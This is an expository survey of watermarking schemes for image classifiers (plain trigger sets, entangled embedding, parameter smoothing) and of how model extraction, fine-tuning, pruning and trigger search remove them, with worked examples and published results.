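# Neural-network watermarks against model stealing: entangled, parameter-smoothed and margin-based schemes compared

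## Trigger-set watermarks and how image classifiers are stolen

A neural-network watermark is a secret property that a model's owner trains into it to recognise copies later. The watermarks described here are for image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Building a good classifier takes a large labelled dataset, computing time and skilled work, and the result is one set of numbers, the network's parameters or weights. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of selling such a model. The owner can send customers the whole network, parameters included, or keep it on a server and charge for each answer through a programming interface (an API). Customers can pass on a network they have been sent, or collect enough answers from an API to train an imitation.

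The usual watermark for a classifier is a trigger set, a small collection of images to which the owner's model gives secret, wrong answers. In the plain version, the owner trains the model normally on the task data and the trigger images together. This works well against someone who copies the model file but poorly against someone who trains an imitation. Three schemes build on the plain version to make the watermark more durable. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, push the network to use the same internal features for trigger images and ordinary images. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, train the model so that the watermark withstands random changes to the parameters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*,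 enlarge the region around each trigger image in which the model gives the secret answer.

### What the owner proves, and how

An owner may want only to recognise a stolen copy, or may also want to convince a court. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) separates these aims, because convincing a third party requires a link between the watermark and the owner's identity. The check must also rarely miss a copy and rarely accuse an honest competitor. These two requirements conflict, since a check that flagged every model would never miss a copy but would accuse every honest competitor.

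To watermark a network with a trigger set, the owner picks perhaps a hundred images, gives each a wrong label, and trains the network on them along with the ordinary data. Large networks have more parameters than their task requires, so they can memorise a hundred exceptions and still perform about as well on everything else. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it the trigger images and counts how often it returns the secret labels. The share of matches is called the trigger-set accuracy. An independently trained classifier is unlikely to label a particular picture of a dog as a cat, so a high share suggests copying, and a statistical test can show whether a moderate share is also evidence of it. The labels must be wrong or meaningless because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, an independent model would also pass a test whose labels most people consider correct.

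Two groups published schemes of this kind in 2018. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues compared three sorts of trigger image: ordinary pictures with overlaid text, ordinary pictures with added noise, and pictures from an unrelated dataset. They correctly verified all their remotely deployed models and reported that the marks withstood fine-tuning and pruning. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues used 100 abstract images as triggers and gave each a random class label. They added two trigger images to every training batch.

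Watermarking barely changed test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Adi and colleagues' unwatermarked network scored 93.42% on test images and 7.0% on the triggers, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. The network they watermarked from the start of training scored 93.81% on test images and 100% on the triggers. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, test accuracy went from 74.01% to 73.67%, while trigger-set accuracy rose from 1.0% to 100%.

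A high match rate is not enough to prove ownership, because anyone can search a stranger's model for a hundred images that it labels oddly and present them as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment to the trigger images and labels, which the owner publishes before any dispute arises, for instance on a time-stamped public board. The commitment hides the images and labels and prevents the owner from changing them later. In a dispute, the owner reveals them and shows that the suspected model agrees with them.

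A dishonest party who sees the trigger images can retrain the copy to classify them correctly. The owner therefore needs a trustworthy judge, several trigger sets to reveal one at a time, or a protocol that proves the match while keeping the images hidden, such as the one Adi and colleagues sketch. The number of separate trigger sets is limited in practice because each one takes up some of the network's capacity, and too many reduce its accuracy.

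### Black-box and white-box verification

In black-box verification, the owner counts matches on a trigger set using only the suspected model's answers, so this works even when the owner can reach the model only through someone else's API. In white-box verification, the owner inspects the model's parameters.

White-box watermarks, which are read from a network's weights, came first. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, embedded the mark by adding a term to the training loss. In the typical form, as Sun and colleagues describe it, the owner keeps a secret matrix and a string of bits. The extra term adjusts a chosen group of weights until multiplying them by the matrix gives a positive number wherever the string has a 1 and a negative number wherever it has a 0, so the owner can recover the string from the signs. The method doesn't use the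 network's answers, so it fails if the thief refuses to hand over the file containing the weights, as Kim and colleagues expect any sensible thief to do.

Black-box verification can fail because whoever runs the stolen model also controls its interface and can refuse to answer queries with pictures that look out of place. An abstract painting sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles is easy to spot. Kim and colleagues instead take their triggers from the ordinary dataset, so only the labels are unusual and the images are harder to filter out.

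Boenisch's review distinguishes the thief's access to the owner's model from the owner's access to the suspected copy. A customer may copy the whole parameter file and then sell answers through an API, so the owner has only black-box access when verifying a white-box theft. A trigger set can also be used for white-box verification. Bansal and colleagues add random noise to the suspected model's weights and measure the trigger-set accuracy many times, which requires the owner to have the weights.

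### Three kinds of theft

Thefts differ in what the thief holds and, more importantly for the watermark, in where the copy's weights start.

The simplest theft is to copy the weights. The thief needs only the file, and the copy keeps every trigger answer because it is the same network. Jia and colleagues note that the plain watermark works as well as their own on such a copy. The thief can then try to remove the watermark by modifying the network. Pruning deletes neurons that are rarely active on ordinary pictures, in the hope that these carry the watermark. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled pictures, so the thief needs labels as well as the file, but much less computing than the owner used.

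Adi and colleagues tested four versions of fine-tuning, updating either the output layer alone or all layers, and starting with either the existing output layer or a randomly reset one. They gave the thief as many images and training rounds as the owner had used. A watermark present from the start of training kept roughly its full trigger-set accuracy under all four. A watermark added to a finished network held up less well, and on CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell steeply when the thief reset the output layer and retrained all layers.

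In distillation, one network trains on the outputs of another. A thief who has the weights but no labels can use the stolen model to label unlabelled images, then train a copy on those labels, starting from the stolen weights. The labels may be soft (the full vector of class probabilities) or hard (only the top class).

Model extraction copies a classifier without access to its file. The thief sends pictures to the source model (the owner's watermarked classifier) through its API, records the answers, and trains a surrogate model on them from random initial weights. This takes query access, unlabelled pictures and enough computing for a full training run. In soft-label extraction as Kim and colleagues define it, the surrogate minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's class probabilities and its own, averaged over the thief's pictures. The divergence is zero when the two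 agree exactly. Hard-label extraction replaces the source's probabilities with a 1 for its top class and 0 elsewhere. Kim and colleagues add a more aggressive variant for a thief who also has true labels, in which one part of the loss measures disagreement with the source and the other measures disagreement with the true labels. Every trigger label is wrong, so the second part works against the watermark.

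Jia and colleagues assume a well-equipped thief who has the source model's training images without their labels, knows the model's architecture, and knows that the owner uses watermarks, but does not know the trigger. An owner can make extraction harder by rounding the probabilities or returning only the top class, but this makes the model less useful to honest customers who want the full probabilities.

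The formal guarantee of Adi and colleagues does not cover extraction. They call a watermark persistent if no thief can remove it in less time than it takes to train an accurate model from scratch. They exclude thieves who do train from scratch, since the resulting model is bound to lack the watermark. This exclusion is reasonable when training from scratch means collecting and labelling a new dataset, but extraction makes such training much easier because the source model supplies the labels.

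How much the starting point and the labels matter shows up in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on copied weights. They marked a network with text-overlay triggers, using the plain method, and gave the thief as much data as the owner. The trigger-set accuracies after 50 rounds of attack were these:

| Attack, starting from the copied weights | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
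|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true labels, learning rate 0.0001 | 45.31% | 17.20% | 18.75% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels, learning rate 0.001 | 50.00% | 14.06% | 0.00% |
| Distillation, hard labels | 42.19% | 29.69% | 7.81% |
| Distillation, soft labels | 96.88% | 81.25% | 96.88% |
| Distillation, hard labels, with a penalty on the weights | 40.63% | 8.00% | 0.00% |

Each value was measured at a single point in the attack, and Bansal and colleagues warn that trigger-set accuracy can swing considerably during an attack. Still, the values within one column differ widely. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the plain watermark almost to chance level, whereas soft-label distillation left four-fifths of it intact, probably because a copied network already agrees with its own soft labels and so training has little to correct. Training on hard labels moves the weights further from their starting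 point, and training on the true labels moves them further still. The fine-tuning results are also hard to reconcile with those of Adi and colleagues, whose watermark survived an attacker with just as much data. The two groups used different triggers and training settings, so a report that a watermark "resists fine-tuning" is reliable only for the particular fine-tuning tested.

A watermark that survives one kind of theft may not survive another. Bansal and colleagues guarantee that their watermark survives if a copy's weights stay within a certain distance of the original's, but this guarantee does not cover a surrogate trained from random weights, which was never near the original. They call extraction the strongest removal attack and concede that their scheme does not withstand it. Authors also use "distillation" and "soft-label attack" ambiguously, both for training that starts from stolen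 weights and for training that starts from random ones.

### Why extraction leaves the mark behind

Jia and colleagues built a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs are two numbers, x1 and x2, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1 if x1 + x2 is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: whenever x2 = −1, a value that never occurs in ordinary use, the output should be 1 whatever x1 is. With R(z) for the larger of z and 0 (the common ReLU unit), and the sigmoid function squeezing any number into the range from 0 to 1, the source model is

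sigmoid( R(x1) + 2·R(x2) − R(x2 + 2) + 2 − 1 ).

The model outputs class 1 when the quantity inside the sigmoid is positive. On ordinary inputs, no R receives a negative value, so each R returns its input unchanged and the quantity simplifies to x1 + x2 − 1, which is exactly the task. At the trigger, R(x2) is 0 and R(x2 + 2) is 1, so the quantity reduces to x1, which is positive, and the model gives the secret answer 1.

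A thief now queries the model with ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers. Jia and colleagues report the result as

sigmoid( 0.96·R(x1) + 0.54·R(x2) + 0.54·R(x2) − 1 ),

which on ordinary inputs is sigmoid(0.96·x1 + 1.08·x2 − 1). This is a good copy: it assigns a different class from the source on only about 3% of the unit square. At x2 = −1, however, both of the x2 units return 0, and the quantity inside the sigmoid is 0.96·x1 − 1. Its largest possible value, at x1 = 1, is −0.04. The copy therefore outputs 0 for every trigger input, and the mark is gone. At x1 = 0.5, for example, the source returns sigmoid(0.5), about 0.62, and the copy sigmoid(−0.52), about 0.37.

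The unit that carries the watermark, R(x2 + 2), also takes part in the ordinary task, but the watermark still did not survive the theft. When x2 is 0 or more, 2·R(x2) − R(x2 + 2) + 2 and plain R(x2) both equal x2. They differ only when x2 is below zero, and the thief never queries the model there. The answers the thief collects therefore fit both expressions equally well, and training on them does not favour the one with the hidden behaviour.

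In a real network the separation tends to be cruder. Jia and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons on MNIST, with a 3 × 3-pixel white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. Marked digits activated largely different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them, presumably because a white square is easier to detect than a digit. The network had roughly split into two parts, and queries with ordinary digits use only one of them. With a larger MNIST network, the plain watermark succeeded on 99.98% of triggers in the source model and on 0.31% in the extracted surrogate, after subtracting the rate at which an unwatermarked model gives the same label.

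Kim and colleagues found the same collapse on CIFAR-10. They gave 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels and trained a source model on these and the remaining data. The surrogate had the same architecture but started from random weights, and the thief queried the source with its own training images, excluding the triggers. The source scored 93.10% on the task and 100% on the trigger set, while the surrogate scored 90.60% and 0%. The thief removed the watermark without needing to know it existed, and lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

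Although these triggers were ordinary photographs, the thief never queried close enough to them for the secret label to apply. The source model learned each trigger as an isolated exception, a wrong label that holds for one picture and hardly any distance around it. In a two-dimensional illustration with artificial data, Kim and colleagues show a plain trigger point lying close to the class boundary and, in the network's internal representation, away from the bulk of the points. The source model labels all the other dog images as dogs, so the surrogate learns to label the trigger image as a dog too.

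That also explains why the surrogate scored 0%, below the 10% or so expected from random guessing. Each trigger is a normal photograph with a deliberately wrong label, so a competent classifier predicts the true class and doesn't match the label. Kim and colleagues tested networks with no watermark on the same kind of trigger set, and those also scored 0%. The owner's test therefore gives the same result for this surrogate as for a model that an honest competitor trained independently.

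## Entangled Watermark Embedding: making the watermark and the task share features

A plain watermark tends to sit in neurons that a thief's ordinary queries hardly activate, as in the small MNIST network with the white-square trigger. Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), which Jia and colleagues designed in response, trains the source model to use the same neurons for the trigger images and the ordinary images of one chosen class. The answers the thief collects then depend partly on the neurons that carry the watermark, so a surrogate trained on those answers should learn some of the watermark.

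Suppose the source is a linear model that computes 2a + 5b, and the thief only sends queries with b = 0. The surrogate can learn the first coefficient, 2, but its second stays at its starting value, say 0, because the outputs contain no information about it. If the owner's trigger is a = 0, b = 1, the source outputs 5 and the surrogate outputs 0. Now suppose a equals b in all the thief's queries. Each output is then 7 times their shared value, and gradient descent from zero brings both coefficients to 3.5. The surrogate now outputs 3.5 on the same trigger, so it has learned much of the secret behaviour even though the thief never sent the trigger.

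More generally, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) state in *Class-feature Watermark* that extraction cannot reproduce a watermark whose representations are orthogonal to those of the thief's queries, and that the watermark survives better the more closely the two align. They also argue that the layer with the least overlap limits the transfer, because orthogonality at any single layer is enough to stop it.

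### The soft nearest neighbour loss

To increase the overlap during training, the owner needs a number that measures it. Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss (SNNL) in the form given by Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*. It takes a set of N points, each belonging to a group, and works as follows. For a point i, pick one of the other points at random, with close points much more likely than distant ones. Work out the probability that the chosen point belongs to the same group as i, and take the negative logarithm. Then average over all the points:

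SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log( Sᵢ / Aᵢ )

Sᵢ is the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) over the other points j in the same group as i, and Aᵢ is the same sum over all other points, whatever their group. The temperature T is a positive number. If each point has only members of its own group nearby, every ratio is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If a point's nearest neighbours belong to the other group, its ratio is small and the loss is large.

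In EWE, the two groups are the trigger images and the ordinary images of the target class, and the points are their representations at some layer of the network. In the simplest case, the layer has a single neuron, so each image is a point on a line. Suppose T is 1, two trigger images are at 0 and 1, and two target-class images are at 10 and 11. For the trigger image at 0, the other trigger image contributes exp(−1), about 0.37, while the nearer target-class image contributes exp(−100), which is negligible. The ratio is 1 to more than 30 decimal places, the same holds for the other three points, and the loss is effectively 0. A network in this state keeps the watermark entirely separate from the task.

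Now suppose the two groups are interleaved, with trigger images at 0 and 2 and target-class images at 1 and 3. For the trigger image at 0, its partner at distance 2 contributes exp(−4), about 0.018, and the target images at distances 1 and 3 contribute about 0.368 and 0.0001. The partner's share of the total is 0.018/0.386, or 0.047, and its negative logarithm is 3.05. For the trigger image at 2, the partner again contributes 0.018, but both target images are at distance 1, so the share falls to 0.024 and its negative logarithm is 3.72. By symmetry, the target images at 3 and 1 also give 3.05 and 3.72, so the average of the four is about 3.4.

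The choice of temperature matters because the loss depends on the scale of the activations as well as on how mixed the groups are. If every position in the interleaved example is multiplied by 10, the trigger images are at 0 and 20 and the target images at 10 and 30. The groups are as mixed as before, but at T = 1 the loss rises from 3.4 to about 300. A network trained to raise the loss at a fixed temperature could therefore do so by inflating its activations, without mixing the groups any further.

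Frosst and colleagues deal with this by defining the loss as its lowest value over all temperatures, which they approximate by adjusting T with gradient descent each time they calculate the loss. Inflating the activations then no longer changes the loss, because a temperature 100 times higher cancels the factor of 10. As T grows, the loss for the interleaved points falls towards log 3, about 1.1, which is the loss from picking one of the other three points at random when only one of them belongs to the same group. The loss for the separated points can still reach 0. Jia and colleagues also learn the temperature, with a separate value for each layer.

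Frosst and colleagues developed the measure for a different purpose, and found that mixing the classes in the hidden layers does not damage a classifier. They trained networks to classify correctly while raising the SNNL between all classes in every layer before the last. Average test accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and, over 100 training runs, from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that early layers detect features that several classes share, and that only the final layers need to separate the classes. This makes EWE plausible, since it depends on the hidden layers having room for a similar overlap between the watermark and one class.

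### How the owner embeds the watermark

The owner first chooses a source class, whose images will carry the trigger, and a target class, which serves as their secret label. (The source class is unrelated to the "source model".) With Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, an owner might put a small white square on pictures of shirts and label them all as bags. All the triggers in EWE share one label, so the network can learn them as a single rule, whereas Adi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues gave each trigger image its own random label.

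Next, the owner decides where on the image to put the square trigger. The gradient of the SNNL with respect to each pixel measures how strongly a small change there would alter the overlap between the candidate images and the target class. The owner slides a window the size of the trigger across this gradient map and places the trigger where the response is largest.

Two further adjustments are optional. Both use the fast gradient sign method, a technique also used to create images that fool classifiers. It changes every pixel once by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of a gradient. One adjustment uses the gradient of the classification loss for the target class, and the other uses the gradient of the SNNL.

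The owner then trains the network on a loss with two parts:

loss = cross-entropy − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ

Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss, and SNNLₗ is the soft nearest neighbour loss at layer l between trigger images and target-class images. Because the SNNL term is subtracted, minimising the total loss pushes the SNNL up. The positive weight κ sets the trade-off between mixing the two groups and accuracy. The SNNL is summed over the layers, which fits Xiao and colleagues' argument that one layer without overlap is enough to lose the watermark.

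Most batches of training images contain few examples of the target class and no triggers, so they cannot be used to measure this overlap. Jia and colleagues therefore interleave ordinary batches, which train the network on the task, with batches of trigger images and target-class images, all labelled as the target class. The owner inserts these at regular intervals, and the network learns the watermark and the overlap from them. Gradient descent also updates each layer's temperature during training.

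The two parts of the loss conflict because the network must distinguish a shirt without the square from a bag, yet represent the same shirt with the square as it would a bag at every layer. It can do both only if a few pixels greatly change its internal representation. This conflict lowers task accuracy, by an average of 0.81 percentage points in the experiments of Jia and colleagues.

### How much of the watermark survives extraction

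To measure how well the watermark survives model stealing, Jia and colleagues trained a surrogate on the source model's labels for its own training data. They compared EWE with the plain trigger-set watermark on image datasets and on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken-word recordings. The table gives the watermark success rate, again after subtracting the rate of an unwatermarked model. The number after each ± is the spread over repeated runs.

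| Dataset | Source model, EWE | Surrogate, plain watermark | Surrogate, EWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90 ± 0.11% | 0.31 ± 0.23% | 65.68 ± 10.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.83 ± 5.86% | 8.96 ± 8.28% | 58.10 ± 12.95% |
| Speech Commands | 96.49 ± 2.18% | 3.55 ± 1.89% | 41.65 ± 22.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, residual network | 94.24 ± 5.47% | 5.68 ± 11.78% | 24.63 ± 17.99% |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 25.74 ± 8.67% | 7.83 ± 14.23% | 18.74 ± 12.30% |
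| CIFAR-100, residual network | 67.87 ± 10.97% | 8.31 ± 15.10% | 21.55 ± 9.76% |

Across the six rows, watermark success in the surrogate averages 38.39% with EWE and 5.77% with the plain watermark. EWE averages 55% in the first three rows but only about 22% in the three rows with residual networks, a deeper design in which each block's input is added back to its output.

The spreads are also large. On CIFAR-10 the gap between the two surrogates is about 11 points, less than the spread of either figure, so stealing an EWE model once could easily leave no more watermark than stealing a plain one once. On MNIST the gap is about six times the spread, so the result there is not in doubt.

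In the CIFAR-10 row, the watermark is also weak before any theft, with a success rate of only 25.74% in the source model. The surrogate keeps almost three-quarters of that, a slightly better proportion than on MNIST, so the main failure on CIFAR-10 is in embedding the watermark. The SNNL term is unlikely to be the cause, because the plain watermark did no better, at 19.90% in the source model. Adi and colleagues had reached 100% on the same dataset with abstract images as triggers, which suggests that the cause is the choice of trigger and the training settings.

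In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) ran Jia and colleagues' code with an 18-layer residual network and found the same weakness. Their CIFAR-10 source model returned the secret label on 15.54% of triggers, which they judged too low to support a claim of ownership.

Jia and colleagues instead test whether the suspected model gives the secret label significantly more often than an unwatermarked model would, and report that an owner can establish this with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries. A rough calculation shows how a low success rate can be enough. Suppose an unwatermarked model gave the secret label on 10 of 100 trigger images, with a typical variation of 3 either way. A surrogate with the average CIFAR-10 success of 18.74% would give it on about 19 more, or 29 in total, which is far outside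 that range. A surrogate one spread below the average would give it on about 16, which only just passes at the 95% level.

The 95% level is also lenient for an accusation of theft. It allows one honest model in twenty to fail the test, so an owner who checks many competitors would soon accuse one wrongly. More queries would help when the surrogate keeps a moderate share of the watermark, but not when it keeps almost none.

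### Why residual networks and many classes weaken it

The two Fashion-MNIST rows use the same images but different networks. Changing to a residual network raises watermark success in the source model from 87.83% to 94.24% but lowers it in the surrogate from 58.10% to 24.63%. This suggests that the residual network stores more of the watermark in features the task does not use.

The structure of residual networks is a likely explanation. An ordinary layer replaces its input x with a new representation F(x), so if F gives the same output for a trigger image and a target-class image, later layers cannot distinguish them. A residual block outputs x + F(x). If the two images differ by d at the block's input and F gives the same output for both, they still differ by d at the block's output. To cancel that difference, F has to produce outputs that differ by exactly −d.

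The trace of the white square can therefore travel through the skip connections from the early layers to the last, where the final layer can read it directly, even if every block's computation treats the two kinds of image alike. This gives the watermark a separate path through the network that the thief's ordinary queries never use. Residual networks also tend to be large, so they have more spare capacity to memorise the triggers separately.

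Having many classes weakens the scheme in another way, because EWE ties the watermark to one target class. If a thief queries with the source model's training images, about one in ten belongs to the target class on CIFAR-10, but only about one in a hundred does on CIFAR-100. The features that the watermark shares with the task then account for much less of what the surrogate has to imitate. The owner also has fewer images per class to work with, 500 on CIFAR-100 against 5,000 on CIFAR-10. And the network must keep the source class distinct from 99 others while pushing its marked images into one of them.

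The experiments do not separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the network design, because the only network with a hundred classes is also residual. The CIFAR-100 surrogate keeps about a third of its source's watermark success, and the residual Fashion-MNIST surrogate, which has ten classes, keeps about a quarter. Going by these figures, the network design accounts for more of the loss than the number of classes does.

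### Pruning and searching for the trigger

A thief may also try to remove the watermark from a stolen model by pruning it, or by fine-pruning, which adds training on ordinary data to recover the lost accuracy. Both methods depend on the watermark's neurons being idle on ordinary images. In an entangled model those neurons also recognise the target class, so they are active on ordinary images and pruning leaves them in place.

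Jia and colleagues tested both methods on EWE and report that a thief cannot prune the watermark away without also losing accuracy on the task. An independent test by Lee and colleagues supports this for simple pruning. Removing the smallest parameters from the fully connected layers of EWE models barely changed the trigger-set accuracy, which fell, for example, from 62.76% to 61.98% on CIFAR-100.

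That result covers two methods. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, surveyed eleven schemes, including EWE, and found that none withstood every removal attack they tried.

A thief can look for the trigger instead of pruning blindly. Neural Cleanse detects backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in someone else's network. A trigger-set watermark is technically a backdoor planted by the owner. For each class, the tool computes the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign images from any other class to that class. A planted trigger acts as a shortcut to its target class, so the change for that class is unusually small.

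Neural Cleanse decides what counts as unusual by computing an anomaly index, described in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). The method finds the median size of the changes for all classes, then the median distance of the sizes from that median. The index is the smallest change's distance from the median size, divided by the median distance times 1.4826. For example, if a network has five classes and the changes have sizes 15, 40, 48, 50 and 52, the median size is 48, the distances from it are 33, 8, 0, 2 and 4, and the median distance is 4. The index is then 33 / (4 × 1.4826), or about 5.6. An index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the network contains a planted trigger.

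Jia and colleagues obtained an index of 8.84 for a network with the plain watermark and 1.24 for one with EWE. A thief using the tool would detect the first watermark but judge the second network clean. The plain network has probably learned that a white square means the target class whatever else is in the picture, which is the kind of shortcut the tool searches for. Entanglement forces the network to connect the marked images with the real features of the target class, which no small patch reproduces on an image from an arbitrary class.

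The index is limited evidence, though, because it comes from one detector built on the assumption that the trigger works on images from every class, whereas the owner marks images from only one. A detector that tested each pair of classes separately might detect the watermark better.

### A thief who knows the scheme

The pruning and detection tests assume a thief who uses general-purpose tools. Jia and colleagues also considered a thief who knows that the owner used EWE and tries during extraction to undo the entanglement between the source and target classes. This thief has to guess which classes the owner chose. On Fashion-MNIST, the watermark success in the surrogate was 48.81% without this countermeasure, 22.82% when the thief guessed the wrong pair, and 6.34% when the thief guessed the right one.

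A correct guess therefore removes nearly all of the protection, leaving watermark success on the surrogate at about the level of a plain watermark after extraction. More surprisingly, a wrong guess removes more than half of the watermark success, even though it targets classes the owner did not use. This may be because pushing any two classes apart disturbs features that many classes share. The remaining 22.82% would usually still pass the owner's statistical test, but by a much smaller margin.

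Jia and colleagues reply that trying every pair of classes would take the thief too much computation. K classes give K(K − 1) ordered pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. If each attempt requires a full extraction, 9,900 attempts are impractical for almost any thief, but 90 are feasible when the network is small and trains quickly. Jia and colleagues themselves ran all 90 pairs in an experiment on how the choice of classes affects the watermark. Their reply is therefore strongest for datasets with many classes, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100, the watermark is already weak after an ordinary extraction.

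A better defence of the scheme is that only the owner has the trigger images, so a thief who trains 90 surrogates has no direct way to tell which of them has lost the watermark. A thief who deploys one at random has a 1 in 90 chance of having chosen the right pair. More computing power does not improve these odds as long as the thief has to commit to a single pair.

In an attack by Lee and colleagues, the attacker knows how the owner makes trigger images but does not need to know which class is the target. For each class in turn, the attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that reproduces images with some alteration, to turn ordinary pictures into ones that resemble the owner's triggers and that the stolen model assigns to that class. The attacker then gives the images from all the autoencoders random wrong labels and uses them together in a single removal attack. Training takes 3 to 12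 minutes per class, which comes to at most two hours for ten classes and between 5 and 20 hours for a hundred. The training time grows with the number of classes rather than the number of class pairs.

This weakens the reply about cost, with two qualifications. First, the attacker in these experiments holds the source model's weights, whereas the thief in the main scenario of Jia and colleagues sees only its answers. That thief could run the same procedure on the surrogate, but the surrogate carries a fainter watermark, so the autoencoders would have less to find. Second, the attack's effect varied by dataset. When Lee and colleagues used it during extraction, the trigger-set accuracy of EWE on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, was 25.00%, compared with 75.78% after extraction without it. On MNIST, trigger-set accuracy was still 96.20% with the attack.

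Xiao and colleagues later developed a removal attack on entangled watermarks that does not require knowing or guessing the trigger or the pair of classes. It needs the surrogate's weights, which the thief has after any extraction, and a small set of ordinary labelled images.

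## Randomised smoothing over parameters: a watermark with a certificate

The evidence for entangled watermarks comes from testing removal attacks and reporting which ones fail, so a new attack can overturn it. Other researchers had already removed the watermarks of several earlier schemes by combining fine-tuning and pruning with distillation or a penalty on the weights. Bansal and colleagues instead proved a certificate, which guarantees that no attack, known or unknown, can push a smoothed version of the trigger-set accuracy below a stated value as long as the thief's copy stays within a stated distance of the source model.

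The distance is the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance between two lists of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. A thief who changes 10,000 weights by 0.01 each has moved the network a distance of 1. The certified radius is how far the weights can move while the guarantee still holds.

### From noisy images to noisy weights

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly to fool a classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. A small alteration barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the defender can calculate how large an alteration the vote is sure to withstand.

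Object detectors return box coordinates as well as class labels, and coordinates are not suited to a majority vote. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore took the median of the noisy outputs and proved a bound on how far it can move. Bansal and colleagues apply that result to f(θ), the trigger-set accuracy of a network with weights θ. They add the noise to the weights because, in a watermark dispute, the trigger images stay fixed and the thief changes the weights.

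To check a suspected network, the owner makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy. The owner then measures each copy's trigger-set accuracy and takes the median. The certificate covers only this white-box check. The owner can still send trigger images to the unmodified network through an API, but the certificate doesn't apply to the result.

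The formal definition uses percentiles, of which the median is the 50% case. With G standing for the random noise,

h_p(θ) = sup{ y : P[ f(θ + G) ≤ y ] ≤ p }

h_p(θ) is the highest accuracy y such that at most a fraction p of the noised copies score y or less. Chiang and colleagues also define an upper version, which differs only when many copies tie on the same score. The certificate needs the lower version, which is the one defined here.

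Averaging the noised copies' accuracies would also give a valid bound, since accuracy always lies between 0 and 100%, but the bound is often weaker. Suppose every noised copy scores exactly 90%. If a thief moves the weights by a distance of σ, the percentile formula still guarantees 90%, while the formula for averages guarantees only about 61%, because the same average could come from 90% of the copies scoring 100% and the rest scoring 0%.

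### The bound and its proof

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−1) is about 0.159. Let δ be the thief's change to the weights, and ε the radius. The guarantee is

h_q(θ) ≤ h_50%(θ + δ) for every δ shorter than ε, where q = Φ(−ε/σ)

The left side is a low percentile of the accuracies the owner measures on the source model before any theft. The right side is the median accuracy the owner will later measure on the thief's copy.

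A network with a single weight shows why this holds. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and the network gives every secret label when the weight is above −1 and none when it is lower. With σ = 1, about 15.9% of the noised copies fall below −1 and fail, so the median accuracy is 100%. If the thief shifts the weight to −0.9, 46% of the copies fail and the median is still 100%. At −1.1, 54% fail and the median drops to 0. The median therefore stays at 100% for any shift shorter than 1. The formula gives the same answer, because for any ε below 1, q is more than 15.9%, and the accuracy at that percentile is 100%.

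This is the worst case for the owner, in which all weights on one side of a boundary fail and the thief moves straight towards it. Chiang and colleagues rely on a known result that establishes this. For any accuracy y, let S(θ) be the share of noised copies of a network θ that score y or less, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. When the weights move a distance d, Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) changes by at most d/σ.

The rest of the proof is short. Let a be h_q(θ), the percentile measured on the source model, and take any accuracy y below a. By the definition of a, S(θ) is at most Φ(−ε/σ), so Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) is at most −ε/σ. The thief moves the weights by less than ε, which adds less than ε/σ. Therefore

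Φ⁻¹( S(θ + δ) ) < −ε/σ + ε/σ = 0

Φ⁻¹ is negative only for shares below one half, so fewer than half of the noised copies of the thief's network score y or less, and the median score is at least y. This holds for every y below a, so the median is at least a.

The owner estimates the percentile from a finite sample. Bansal and colleagues use 10,000 noised copies. With σ = 1 and a radius of 1, q is Φ(−1), or 0.159, so the certificate is roughly the 1,587th lowest of the 10,000 accuracies. The number of sampled copies below the true percentile varies by chance, typically by about 37 either way, so to be 99% sure of not overstating the guarantee, the owner uses about the 1,500th lowest instead. Before this correction, the rank at the same σ is 2,743 for a radius of 0.6 and 1,151 for a radius of 1.2, so a larger radius makes the certificate depend on worse copies.

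### Training a network to withstand the noise

An ordinary network would score poorly on this test because noise in the weights damages the watermark as well as the network's other behaviour. So the owner has to train the source model to keep the trigger images' secret labels across a wide region around the final weights.

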